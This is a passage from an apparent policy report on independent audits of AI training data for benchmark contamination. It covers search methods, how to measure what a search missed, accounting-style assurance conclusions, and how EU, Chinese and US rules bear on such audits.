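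Model X's 15 trillion tokens would be roughly 73 terabytes of text. At infini-gram mini's speed, one server could index it in about 80 days, and 80 servers could do it in about a day. The index would take up about 32 terabytes. This is a small job for a company that can train such a model, and it only has to be done once, since each search then takes seconds.

The auditor may be able to search the corpus without indexing it. Li and colleagues indexed the test problems and compared the corpus against them. They used one workstation and about 6 gigabytes of memory to compare 4,027 problems with 12.9 billion 13-grams. A developer could run the same program on its private data without showing the data to anyone. However, every new search needs another pass through the corpus, so indexing the corpus is better if the auditor expects to ask many follow-up questions.

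A developer could also keep a Bloom filter, a compact record used to check whether a given string was in the data. It can produce false positives but never false negatives. The 2024 survey describes a version for training data that outsiders can query. The filter would be useful as a first check for exact copies but would not detect reworded ones.

Searching by meaning takes far more computing than text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, Model X's whole corpus would take about 4,500 chip-days. A leading developer could do that in four or five days with 1,000 chips, but a nonprofit auditor probably couldn't afford it. The later training stages need much less computing because they have much less text. Olmo 3's post-training data, at about 4.4 gigabytes, would take only six or seven chip-hours. A sensible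 compromise would be to search all of the post-training data and the mathematical parts of the pretraining data by meaning, and to use text matching for the rest.

### Measuring what the search missed

An auditor can measure the search's recall by planting altered test problems and counting how many it finds. The auditor would take a few hundred MATH problems, reword some, translate some, change the numbers in others, and mix them into a copy of the corpus, since the planted problems must never get into data that the developer later uses for training. Someone outside the search team should write and hide them, because the team could otherwise design its search around the changes it knew about, even without meaning to.

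Decoys, such as new problems on the same topics, are also worth planting to measure false alarms. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* uses a similar design to test detectors that examine a model. The researchers trained a small model on 200 questions from SQuAD and held back another 200 to check whether a detector could distinguish the two groups.

Planting test questions can expose a method that looks sound but doesn't work. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's accuracy on original and rewritten questions. The researchers deliberately trained a model on test questions, which raised its accuracy by 49 points, but the audit missed the contamination. The model answered all 100 original questions and 98 of the 100 rewritten ones correctly, so there was almost no difference to detect. Although this audit examined a model rather than a corpus, a corpus search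 could also fail without any sign that it had.

An auditor that knows a search's recall can work out how many leaked problems an empty result rules out. If the search finds each leaked problem with probability *r*, and the misses are independent, it misses all of *k* leaked problems with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The best and worst of OpenMined's three keyword searches had recalls of 0.79 and 0.57. At 0.79, the search would miss both of two leaked problems only 4.4% of the time, so an empty result rules out two or more with 95% confidence. At 0.57, it would miss all three of three leaked problems 8% of the time and all four of four 3.4% of the time, so an empty result rules out only four or more at the same confidence level.

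The Model X claim allows up to 50 leaked problems, so the auditor can find some and still support it. With a recall of 0.79, finding 34 or fewer would let the auditor say with 95% confidence that no more than 50 had leaked. With a recall of 0.57, the limit would be 22. If the auditor found more than the limit but no more than 50, the search alone would not show whether the claim was true.

These calculations assume that the auditor knows the recall precisely. If it plants 500 problems and finds 79% of them, the margin of error on its recall estimate is about four percentage points. With only 50 planted problems, the margin is about 11 points.

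A bigger problem is that the search's misses may not be independent. If the search can't find Korean text, it will miss every problem in a Korean textbook, not a random 21% of them. An overall recall of 0.79 could combine a recall of nearly 1 for English copies with nearly 0 for Korean ones, so the auditor should measure recall separately for rewording, translation, new numbers and any other change it considers likely.

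The auditor can plant only the kinds of copy it has thought of. The 2026 taxonomy *Benchmark Contamination* argues that detection can reveal contamination but never rule it out. This seems right for contamination in general, but a bit too pessimistic about an audit of a specific claim. A search that finds 95% of planted translations and no real ones is good evidence that few translated problems leaked, though it could miss problems disguised in other ways.

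### Code, images and reinforcement learning tasks

Text matching works best on problems with distinctive wording, such as long maths questions. Code is harder to match because every variable can be renamed, or the programming language changed, without altering what the program does. Spiesberger and colleagues found a solution to the sphere exercise, which MBPP sets in Python, written as a three-line function in another language. They also ran tools designed to detect copied code on the MBPP pairs, but these removed only about 0.2% of them.

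When a test is based on real software, a model may have seen the answer in its training data even if nobody copied the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes bugs from public projects, and the projects' later code usually contains the fixes. The auditor should therefore search separately for the bug report, the fix and the tests that check it, and report which it found. A developer could reasonably defend having the fixed code in its corpus, but would find it harder to defend having the bug report paired with the fix.

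Yang and colleagues show how little an outsider can learn about contamination without access to the training corpus. They asked GPT-4.1 which files a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. One of its three guesses was right for 71% of SWE-bench Verified bugs and 61% of similar bugs from the same projects. But with 100 pairs of bugs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 23 percentage points. They also wrote a program to detect whether a model had reproduced part of the real fix, but it failed their validation. Both of the matches it reported for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were false.

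Their paper also describes how an AI agent with web access can look up the answer during the test, a leak that no search of the training data would find. In a trial with 40 search queries about SWE-bench tasks, seven led directly to information about the solution. The auditor should therefore ask for the test run's settings and logs as well as the training data.

Searching for matching text may not reveal contamination in benchmarks that use images. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a model answers questions about microscope slides of tissue in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*. They compared the patient codes attached to the slides and found that every patient in one test set also appeared in another project's training set. A model might have recognized a patient's tissue even if the questions were entirely new. The same test set shared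 no patients with its own project's training set, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied slides for that training set. A model could learn how each hospital stains and scans its slides and use that as a shortcut.

The researchers could do this because a public archive gives each slide a code for the patient and the hospital. Most web images have no such codes, so an auditor would have to compare the images directly. For Model X, the auditor should at least extract the text from scanned worksheets and photographs of textbooks, in case the model learned MATH problems from images.

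Reinforcement learning tasks for AI agents may be the hardest to compare, because a task can include a simulated office, a database, a set of tools and a program that checks the result. Two tasks may share a short opening instruction and nothing else, or use different instructions for the same job. *AssetForge* (2026), which describes a method for generating office tasks, compared two sets of 6,000 training tasks with all 600 public tasks in the AutomationBench benchmark. It looked for identical instructions, identical structure in the starting data and result-checking programs, and shared record numbers, and found no matches. It also checked for similar meaning, using control examples to calibrate the comparison.

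An auditor could copy most of this, though adding a single record to a test task might well change its structure enough to avoid a match. Where two tasks look alike, the auditor could run the benchmark's reference solution in the training task. If the training task's checking program accepted it, the two would probably be the same task in different words.

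## Writing the conclusion: what an auditor can certify

Suppose the auditor finds 21 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in Model X's training data. The search caught 395 of the 500 altered problems that another team had planted (79%), and the training logs agree with the developer's file lists to within 0.01%. These results favor the developer, who claimed that at most 50 problems had leaked. The auditor must report them without promising more than the evidence supports. Accountants have standard wording for this, which varies with how much the auditor is willing to vouch for.

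### Three kinds of engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants, including for work on subjects other than company accounts. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of steps agreed with the client and reports what they found, without giving an opinion. For Model X, the report might read:

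> We searched the files in Annex A for the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, using the programs and matching rules in Annex B. We found 21 of the problems. The same programs found 395 of 500 altered problems that another team had planted in a copy of the data. We express no opinion on the developer's claim.

Under this standard, another accountant who followed the same steps should get equivalent results. This requirement is easier to meet for exact matches than for rewordings, because two careful readers can disagree about whether one problem is a rewording of another. The report could include each reader's count, but not establish which was right. The international ethics code for accountants also has no independence rule for this kind of work, so the contract for a contamination audit would have to add one.

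The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers the two kinds of engagement in which the auditor does reach a conclusion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work for a meaningful conclusion but accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and phrases the conclusion negatively:

> Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that more than 50 of the 5,000 problems appear in Model X 2.1's training data.

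In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively:

> In our opinion, at most 50 of the 5,000 problems appear in the data on which the developer trained Model X 2.1.

Current methods can support the first form, and probably the second if the developer cooperates fully. They can't yet support the third for a whole corpus. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but few outsiders hold records of which files reached a model, so the evidence of completeness comes mostly from the developer. The search may also have missed kinds of copy that nobody thought to plant.

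The auditor might be able to give a positive opinion on part of the data. If the log and the task list for Model X's reinforcement learning match item by item, the auditor could search every task and have people read every doubtful case. The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different parts of a subject, at different levels of assurance, so one report could give reasonable assurance about the reinforcement learning tasks and limited assurance about the pretraining data.

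"Limited assurance" covers a wide range of work. Brundage and colleagues use the term for AAL-1, their lowest level. Their sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of a certain ability. That wording is much like the second form above, but an auditor who had searched all of Model X's data would have far better evidence. Readers can tell the difference only from the description of the work, which the IAASB's standard requires. A limited assurance report must also state that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance report would.

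### Five possible certificates

A developer might ask an auditor to certify any of five things. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Certificate | Best available evidence | What an auditor could write today |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran its stated filter | The filter's code, settings and logs, and a rerun on saved data | A positive opinion, if the developer kept the unfiltered data |
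| The auditor found no match under a stated definition | A search of the files provided, tested with planted problems | Findings, with the measured recall |
| The corpus was complete | Training logs, file lists, hashes and compute records | Limited assurance, assuming no deliberate deception |
| Contamination did not inflate the score | Results on leaked, clean and newly written questions | An estimate with a wide range |
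| The developer did not train towards the test | Records of how staff chose the data | Findings about the records examined |

The first certificate is the easiest to issue because the auditor can rerun the filter and compare the result with the removal log. It is also the least useful, since a filter can run as designed and still miss every reworded benchmark problem.

The second certificate is fairly easy to issue because it describes what the auditor did. It becomes much harder if the developer wants to drop the words "in the files provided", because the statement then also depends on the third certificate. For Model X, the auditor couldn't issue the second certificate because it had found 21 problems, but it could still support the developer's claim of at most 50. This is another reason for developers to avoid promising zero.

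The fourth certificate covers the model's score, which can be wrong for reasons other than contamination. While testing small models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%, and they helped fix it. That error lowered scores, but another could raise them. A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, which a search of the training data would not detect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that one leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before publishing the top scorer.

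It may be easier to test the score on new questions that the developer never sees. Trask and colleagues did something similar when they ran Google's private model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on confidential safety-test prompts in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Google didn't see the prompts, and the evaluators didn't see the model's weights. Before sending anything, each side could check a signed fingerprint of the software that would handle its data.

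The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against a user. Google provided both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers. Evaluators could still use the same arrangement to test whether Model X does as well on new competition problems as on MATH.

An auditor probably can't issue the fifth certificate. A developer can train towards a test without using any of its questions, for example by keeping whichever data mix gives the best MATH score, as AI2 openly did in part for Olmo 3. An auditor could examine 40 decisions about the data mix and report that staff had looked at MATH scores in 31 of them. That would be informative, but the auditor can't examine every decision, and there is no clear line between training towards the test and training the model to be good at maths, which the developer also wants.

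### When a finding is large enough to matter

Accountants call an error material if it is large enough to influence the people relying on the report. The Model X claim includes a limit, but a result just under it needs extra care. In an example from the IAASB, if a rule permits a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, the auditor may need to do more work. An auditor who found 45 leaked problems should also do more work, especially because the search will have missed some.

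Many developers will have published a score without setting any limit, so the auditor has to judge how much the leak affected the score. Suppose Model Y answered 410 of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly (82.0%), and the auditor finds 40 of the questions in the training data. The model got 38 of those 40 right (95%) and 372 of the other 460 (80.9%).

Nobody knows how many of the 40 leaked questions the model would have got right without the leak, so nobody knows how much contamination added to the score. If the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have got about 32 right instead of 38, and the leak added 1.1 points, the difference between 82.0% and 80.9%. If it would have got 38 right anyway, the leak added nothing. If it would have got none right, the leak added 7.6 points, and the score without those answers would be 74.4%.

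The true figure may well be above 32, because leaked questions are often easier, and a model might get 95% on them without having memorised any. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and share them less widely. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo 3's data.

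Even in an experiment, it is hard to make two groups of questions equivalent. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers put the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training data, repeating some more than others. After much more training, they found a significant effect for the most repeated questions, which appeared 144 times, and for the least repeated, but not for those in between. They suspected that the groups differed systematically. An auditor, who can't choose which questions leak, should expect larger differences between groups.

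The 80.9% may also be too high. The search could have missed some leaked questions, and training on the 40 may have helped the model with the other 460. A small gap between the full and clean scores is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark was sound. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-tumor scans, calls a gap near zero "the dangerous one" because people so often mistake it for a sign that the benchmark is sound. Its protocol also tests each model on a separate set of scans, after removing any that appear in the training data.

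Whether the leak is material depends on how people use the score. If Model Y's closest rival scored 81.5%, a 1.1-point correction would reverse their order, but if the rival scored 70%, Model Y would still be ahead even if it got no credit for the 38 leaked answers. The auditor should publish all three figures (82.0%, 80.9% and 74.4%), and preferably a result on new questions of similar difficulty, so that readers can judge whether the leak matters for their use.

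A developer that planned ahead could produce a better estimate. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes deliberately training on some test questions to measure how much known leaks raise the score, then using that measurement to correct for accidental leaks. The paper tests the method in simulations with pairs of models, where the clean model in each pair provides the correct result for comparison. A commercial developer, which usually has no clean model, would have to plant the questions before training and give up part of its benchmark.

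### How much leaked questions raise scores

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found very different effects of contamination on benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports one of the largest. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The contaminated model's score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, but didn't change on AMC 2023, another maths test. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, did better on average than the contaminated one but worse on two of the six tests.

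A leak in pretraining can affect benchmark scores even if each question appears only once. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in some inserted text, including test questions. One copy was enough to raise accuracy on the PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA benchmarks. However, when models had seen questions as multiple choice and were then tested in a fill-in format, their accuracy could fall as the number of copies rose.

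The Model Y calculation depends most on whether a leak also raises a model's score on questions that didn't leak. The table compares the Hubble results with those of Spiesberger and colleagues, who fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of each benchmark.

| Leaked material | Effect on leaked questions | Effect on the benchmark's other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of MuSR, in fine-tuning | About +20 points | About +20 points |
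| Half of ZebraLogic, in fine-tuning | +11.5 points | +6.5 points |
| Half of MBPP, in fine-tuning | About +17 points | About +2 points |
| Single copies, in Hubble's pretraining | Accuracy rose on three benchmarks | Mostly no gain, and a loss on WinoGrande |

A clean subset would have hidden nearly all of the inflation on MuSR and very little of it on MBPP. The difference from Hubble may partly come from the worked solutions that Spiesberger and colleagues added, which a stronger model had written. These could have taught Olmo 3 how to approach that kind of question. If so, 40 leaked questions with full solutions in a fine-tuning set should worry an auditor more than 40 stray copies on web pages. The fine-tuning experiments also leaked half of each benchmark, whereas Model Y's leak was only 8%, so it probably affected the other questions less.

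A contaminated model's score also depends on the settings the developer uses for the test. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. The models were very small, but an auditor should still report the settings behind a score, and could rerun the test at a higher temperature as an easy extra check.

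None of these experiments provides a rate for converting leaked questions into points on the benchmark. For now, an auditor can measure a leak much better than its effect on the score, so the main conclusion should be about the leak.

### Qualified and refused conclusions

Sometimes the auditor can't get all the evidence, or the evidence contradicts the claim. The IAASB has separate forms of conclusion for these cases:

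- **A qualified conclusion** supports the claim "except for" a stated problem. Suppose a vendor's contract prevents the auditor from seeing one small dataset, and the invoice describes it as Portuguese court records. The auditor could support the claim except for the possible effect of that dataset.
- **An adverse conclusion** rejects the claim. If the auditor finds 70 leaked MATH problems, the claim that at most 50 leaked is false.
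- **A disclaimer** means that the auditor refuses to conclude either way. If nobody can explain 0.2 trillion tokens in Model X's logs, a qualification would be too weak. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so the gap could hold more than 140,000 copies of it.

A developer that expects a bad result might withhold data to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse conclusion. The accounting standard partly prevents this by requiring the report to describe both the lack of evidence and any material error the auditor knows of. An auditor who found 70 leaked problems before the developer cut off access would still report them.

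The auditor also has to ask the developer to state in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. If the developer refuses, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust the developer's other statements. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without a good reason. For contamination, it seems fairer for the auditor to disclaim a conclusion and name what the developer withheld, because a refusal is suspicious but doesn't show that any test question leaked.

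A developer might also try to change its claim after seeing a draft of the report. If it had claimed that at most 50 problems leaked and the auditor found 70, it could raise the limit to 100 and ask for a favorable conclusion. The new claim might be true, but the report should also include the original one. Otherwise, the developer could always set its limit after learning the result.

### When a certificate expires

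A conclusion about Model X 2.1 applies to one set of weights. If the developer trains the model further, the conclusion remains true of the old weights but doesn't cover the new ones. The auditor can update the conclusion by searching only the added data, provided the developer can show that the new model started from the audited weights.

A conclusion about the score is harder to update, because further training on clean data can bring back the effect of an old leak, as it did in the experiments by Kocyigit and Yildirim. Tests of inflation should therefore use the version customers get, and the developer should pay for a new test after each round of training.

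Brundage and colleagues want certificates to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one changes. They note that AI has no agreed rule for how large a change should trigger a new review. A contamination certificate can mostly avoid this problem, since it covers only the weights with the stated fingerprint. But customers usually can't check the fingerprint of a model they use over the internet, and a developer may update a model without renaming it. The developer should have to tell the auditor about every such update, and a public page should show which version the certificate covers.

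New evidence can also undermine a conclusion about the old weights. A former employee might reveal a missing dataset, or a better search method might find translated benchmark items the first one missed. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor has no duty to keep checking after signing, but has to respond to facts that might have changed the report. A contamination auditor should respond by publishing a correction or withdrawing the certificate.

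### Who may rely on the report, and who may sue

An accountant who carries out agreed procedures can restrict who uses or receives the report, for instance if outsiders are likely to misunderstand it. A contamination audit is meant to inform people who can't see the data, so such a restriction would defeat its purpose. The auditor should expect customers, investors and rivals to rely on the report, and should name them as intended readers.

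It is less clear who could sue if the report were wrong. Courts have often limited who can sue an auditor for negligence, even among people who relied on the audit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants who had certified a company's balance sheet, but said they might be liable for fraud. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Some other courts have allowed broader claims.

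Nobody has yet audited a leading developer's corpus for contamination, so no court has ruled on such a report. Customers might have a stronger case if the report named them as intended readers, but it would usually be difficult for them to show that they lost money because a maths score was a few points too high.

The developer may be more likely to sue. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company could sue an auditor over honest findings that hurt its sales or share price. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so even a weak lawsuit could ruin one, and some might turn down the audits that matter most. The researchers propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but narrow enough that somebody remains liable for harm.

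A contract could provide some of this protection now. The developer could promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, and both sides could agree on a cap on damages. The cap shouldn't apply to fraud or to reporting searches that never took place. Without that exception, readers would have less reason to trust the report.

### Keeping a narrow certificate narrow

A developer with a favorable report on MATH will probably want to advertise Model X as "independently audited". Many readers would take this to mean that all its scores are reliable, or even that the model is safe, neither of which the auditor would have checked.

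The developer can encourage this mistake by choosing which benchmarks to have audited. If it reports scores on 30 benchmarks and knows that three are clean, it could pay for an audit of only those three. Accountants must not accept agreed procedures that they know are inappropriate for the engagement's purpose, and the IAASB gives the example of procedures selected to bias readers. A contamination auditor should at least list every benchmark on which the developer reported a score and mark the ones that nobody checked.

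The choice of words also matters. In reports on agreed procedures, the IAASB advises caution with "we certify", "we verify", "audit" and "assurance", because readers may think the accountant is giving an opinion. "Certified clean" would be a poor label for any contamination report, including one that reaches a conclusion. A short public version of the Model X report could read:

> An outside auditor searched the training data provided for Model X 2.1 and found 21 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. The search missed about one in five planted test problems. The auditor did not check other benchmarks, the model's safety or whether its MATH score reflects general mathematical ability.

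The contract should let the developer quote this statement only in full, and should ban badges and shorter versions. If the developer includes the auditor's full report in a model card, the auditor should read the rest of the card before publication, as the IAASB requires when an assurance report appears in a larger document. An auditor who found "contamination-free" printed next to the MATH score could ask the developer to remove it, and publish a correction if the developer refused.

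## Laws, incentives and objections: why such audits are not required

None of the main AI laws requires an outside check for test questions in a developer's training data. The EU, China and Illinois all provide for some inspection of AI developers, but their lawmakers were concerned with unfair decisions, unlawful content and catastrophic accidents rather than inflated benchmark scores. General laws against deceptive advertising might cover a score that a developer knew to be false, but they don't give outsiders routine access to the data that would prove it.

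The table compares the rules that come closest. Only the EU's Code of Practice mentions contamination, and it does so in a glossary.

| Rule | Who gets access | To what | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notified bodies and market authorities | Training, validation and testing data | Checking that the system meets the Act's requirements |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | Documents, information and the model | Checking compliance and investigating serious risks |
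| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | The model, and relevant training data where appropriate | Assessing how dangerous the model is |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Mainly the company itself | Samples of the training data | Finding unlawful or "unhealthy" content |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials the audit reasonably needs | Checking that the developer follows its safety plan |
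| White House accord | An auditor the developer hires | Not specified | Assessing safety controls |

### The EU

The EU AI Act gives public authorities the kind of access a contamination auditor needs, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 74 gives the national authorities that police products on the market "full access" to these systems' training, validation and testing data, where their work requires it. Annex VII gives similar access to notified bodies, the independent organizations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale.

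An authority that had both the training data and the testing data could search the training data for test items. It might have good reason to, because the Act also requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is. If a company declared that its hiring software was 94% accurate, the authority could check whether the job applications used to test it had been in the training data.

An authority would find it much harder to obtain Model X's training data. A general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system in itself, and a company that built hiring software on Model X wouldn't have the data to hand over. The authority would also have to keep any data it obtained confidential. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital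 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

General-purpose models have separate rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls from August 2, 2026. Developers must document the sources of their training data and how they filtered it, so the Commission could probably ask Model X's developer how it removed test questions. But the Commission's power to evaluate models refers to the model and its source code, not to the corpus, so it might get a description of the filter but be unable to search the corpus for test questions the filter missed.

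The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sees a strong incentive for developers to sign, because regulators will presume that those who follow the Code are complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced models and requires rigorous evaluations of them. The glossary lists "preventing use of test data in training" among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Developers also have to give outside evaluators relevant training data where appropriate, and can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which closes one way that questions leak.

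This could support a search for contamination, but only in tests of serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can also skip the outside evaluation if it looks for a qualified evaluator and finds none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

Contamination could let a model wrongly qualify for that last exemption. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the older one on certain benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't add to the risk. Suppose the older model would get 60% on a biology test by ability alone, but scored 70% because it had trained on some of the questions. A new model that scored 68% without having trained on any of them would look slightly less capable, though it was eight points better. The Code requires developers to consider other evidence and allow for measurement error, so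 the scores alone wouldn't determine whether the new model qualified. Still, a regulator reviewing such an exemption would have good reason to want a search of the older model's training data.

### China

China's standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, is the only one of these rules with numerical targets for checking training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) bars companies from using a data source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". This category includes incitement against the state, pornography, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property.

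An appendix describes two further checks for each type of data, such as text or images. People check at least 4,000 random items, and 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass. The appendix is only "for reference". Companies mostly apply the standard to themselves, though regulators and outside evaluators can use it too. The translators of the English version are unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are.

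Benchmark questions aren't among the prohibited content, and the smaller sample would be nearly useless for finding them. Reading 4,000 items is a reasonable way to learn whether 4% of a dataset is unlawful. But if 100 of 10 billion documents contained MATH problems, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of including one.

The 10% check would work better if the software searched for the right text. If 50 MATH problems had each leaked once, a 10% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But an auditor who found five leaked problems in the sample could conclude only that the total was probably between 15 and 120, which wouldn't settle a claim that at most 50 had leaked.

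The standard also suggests that companies keep a bank of questions about safety risks, use it to improve the model, and then retest the model. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but if a company trains on the same questions it uses for the retest, the new score may partly reflect memorization. The appendix calls for updating its main question bank at least once a month, which should help.

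### Illinois and other states

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk, including whether it has followed its own published safety plan. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

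Several of these rules would suit a contamination audit:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer can make it work on site and restrict copying and note-taking.
- The developer has 30 days to publish the report, and has to describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows.

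The Act's audit rules don't mention training data, benchmarks or contamination. If a developer's safety plan promised to keep tests of dangerous abilities out of its training data, an auditor could reasonably ask to check, but it would have no such reason to check a MATH score. The Act's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and the safety plan, so a developer could exaggerate its maths results without violating it. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the Act's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

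California and New York have no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes their frontier AI laws as generally relying on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three states' laws are otherwise very similar and that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. A national standard limited to what the three laws share would not require even a safety audit.

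A separate California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including how they cleaned and filtered it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the first summaries vague. An auditor could learn almost nothing useful from OpenAI's summary, which lists public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr argues that even a full account of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable, because it would not explain why they chose the data. The argument seems right for questions such as whose work a developer used. For contamination, the contents matter more than the reasons, because leaked test questions make a score doubtful even if they entered the data by accident.

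Some states are also starting to regulate auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to several of the bills, describes two new California laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for outside verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. These measures could make qualified auditors easier to find, but a registry designed for safety firms might shut out a university team that only wanted to search training data for maths problems.

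### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but it originally set no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published deadlines on December 3. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

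None of the published commitments mentions benchmark scores, contamination or training data. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish. All six companies could meet the December deadline before an auditor had examined any training data.

The accord could still make a contamination audit easier to arrange. Each company will already have an auditor under contract, and adding a search for two or three benchmarks should take less time than negotiating a new agreement. Desai complains that the accord does not define the auditors' qualifications, and a firm hired to review safety procedures might need help to search a corpus. But the published commitments would not stop a company from asking for the extra work.

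### Who would gain and who would pay

Businesses that choose models partly by their scores would benefit most from a verified score. Suppose a reliable MATH score for Model X is worth $10,000 to each of 200 companies, and an audit costs $500,000. Together the companies would gain $2 million, but none would pay for the audit alone. Each would rather wait for someone else to pay and then read the report for free.

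The developer can more easily pay for an audit, but its reasons to do so depend on its reputation. A little-known company with a surprisingly high score could gain a lot, because many buyers won't believe the score without an audit. Meta might have gained from one in April 2025, if its denial that it had trained on test sets was true. A market leader whose customers already trust its scores has less reason to volunteer, because an audit would add little to that trust and could damage it.

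Competition can't be relied on to make developers accept audits, because even those with clean data may have other reasons to refuse, including trade secrets and copyright lawsuits. Without those reasons, developers with clean data would in theory volunteer first, buyers would become suspicious of the rest, and a refusal would eventually look like an admission of contamination. As it is, buyers can't tell whether a developer that refuses is worried about its benchmark scores or about a publisher's copyright claim.

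A developer could also search its own data first and volunteer for an audit only if the result was good. The public would still learn from the audit that the score was sound. But some developers may prefer not to search, because if they found 400 leaked problems, they would know that their published score was doubtful, and repeating it would be harder to defend as an honest mistake.

Companies with clean training data would gain if an audit exposed a rival's inflated score. They can't order such an audit, but they could press benchmark owners and large customers to ask for one. A public leaderboard could list audited and unaudited scores separately at almost no cost, and a government buying AI services could give extra weight to audited scores. The EU's Code rewards developers for making a voluntary commitment, and developers would probably need a similar reward to agree to a contamination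 audit.

### Objections from developers

Developers use similar chips and many of the same published methods, so the choice of training data may be one of the few things that set a model apart. xAI challenged California's training-data law, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets and by compelling speech. According to Orr, a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

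An audit would make less public than that law does, because readers would learn how many test problems leaked but not what else was in the corpus. However, the developer would have to let an outsider search the data. The EU and Illinois combine access with confidentiality rules, and US courts have arranged inspections of training data on similar terms. A risk remains because auditors can't forget what they learn, for example that a third of the maths data came from one vendor. Searching the corpus with programs that return only counts would remove most of this risk.

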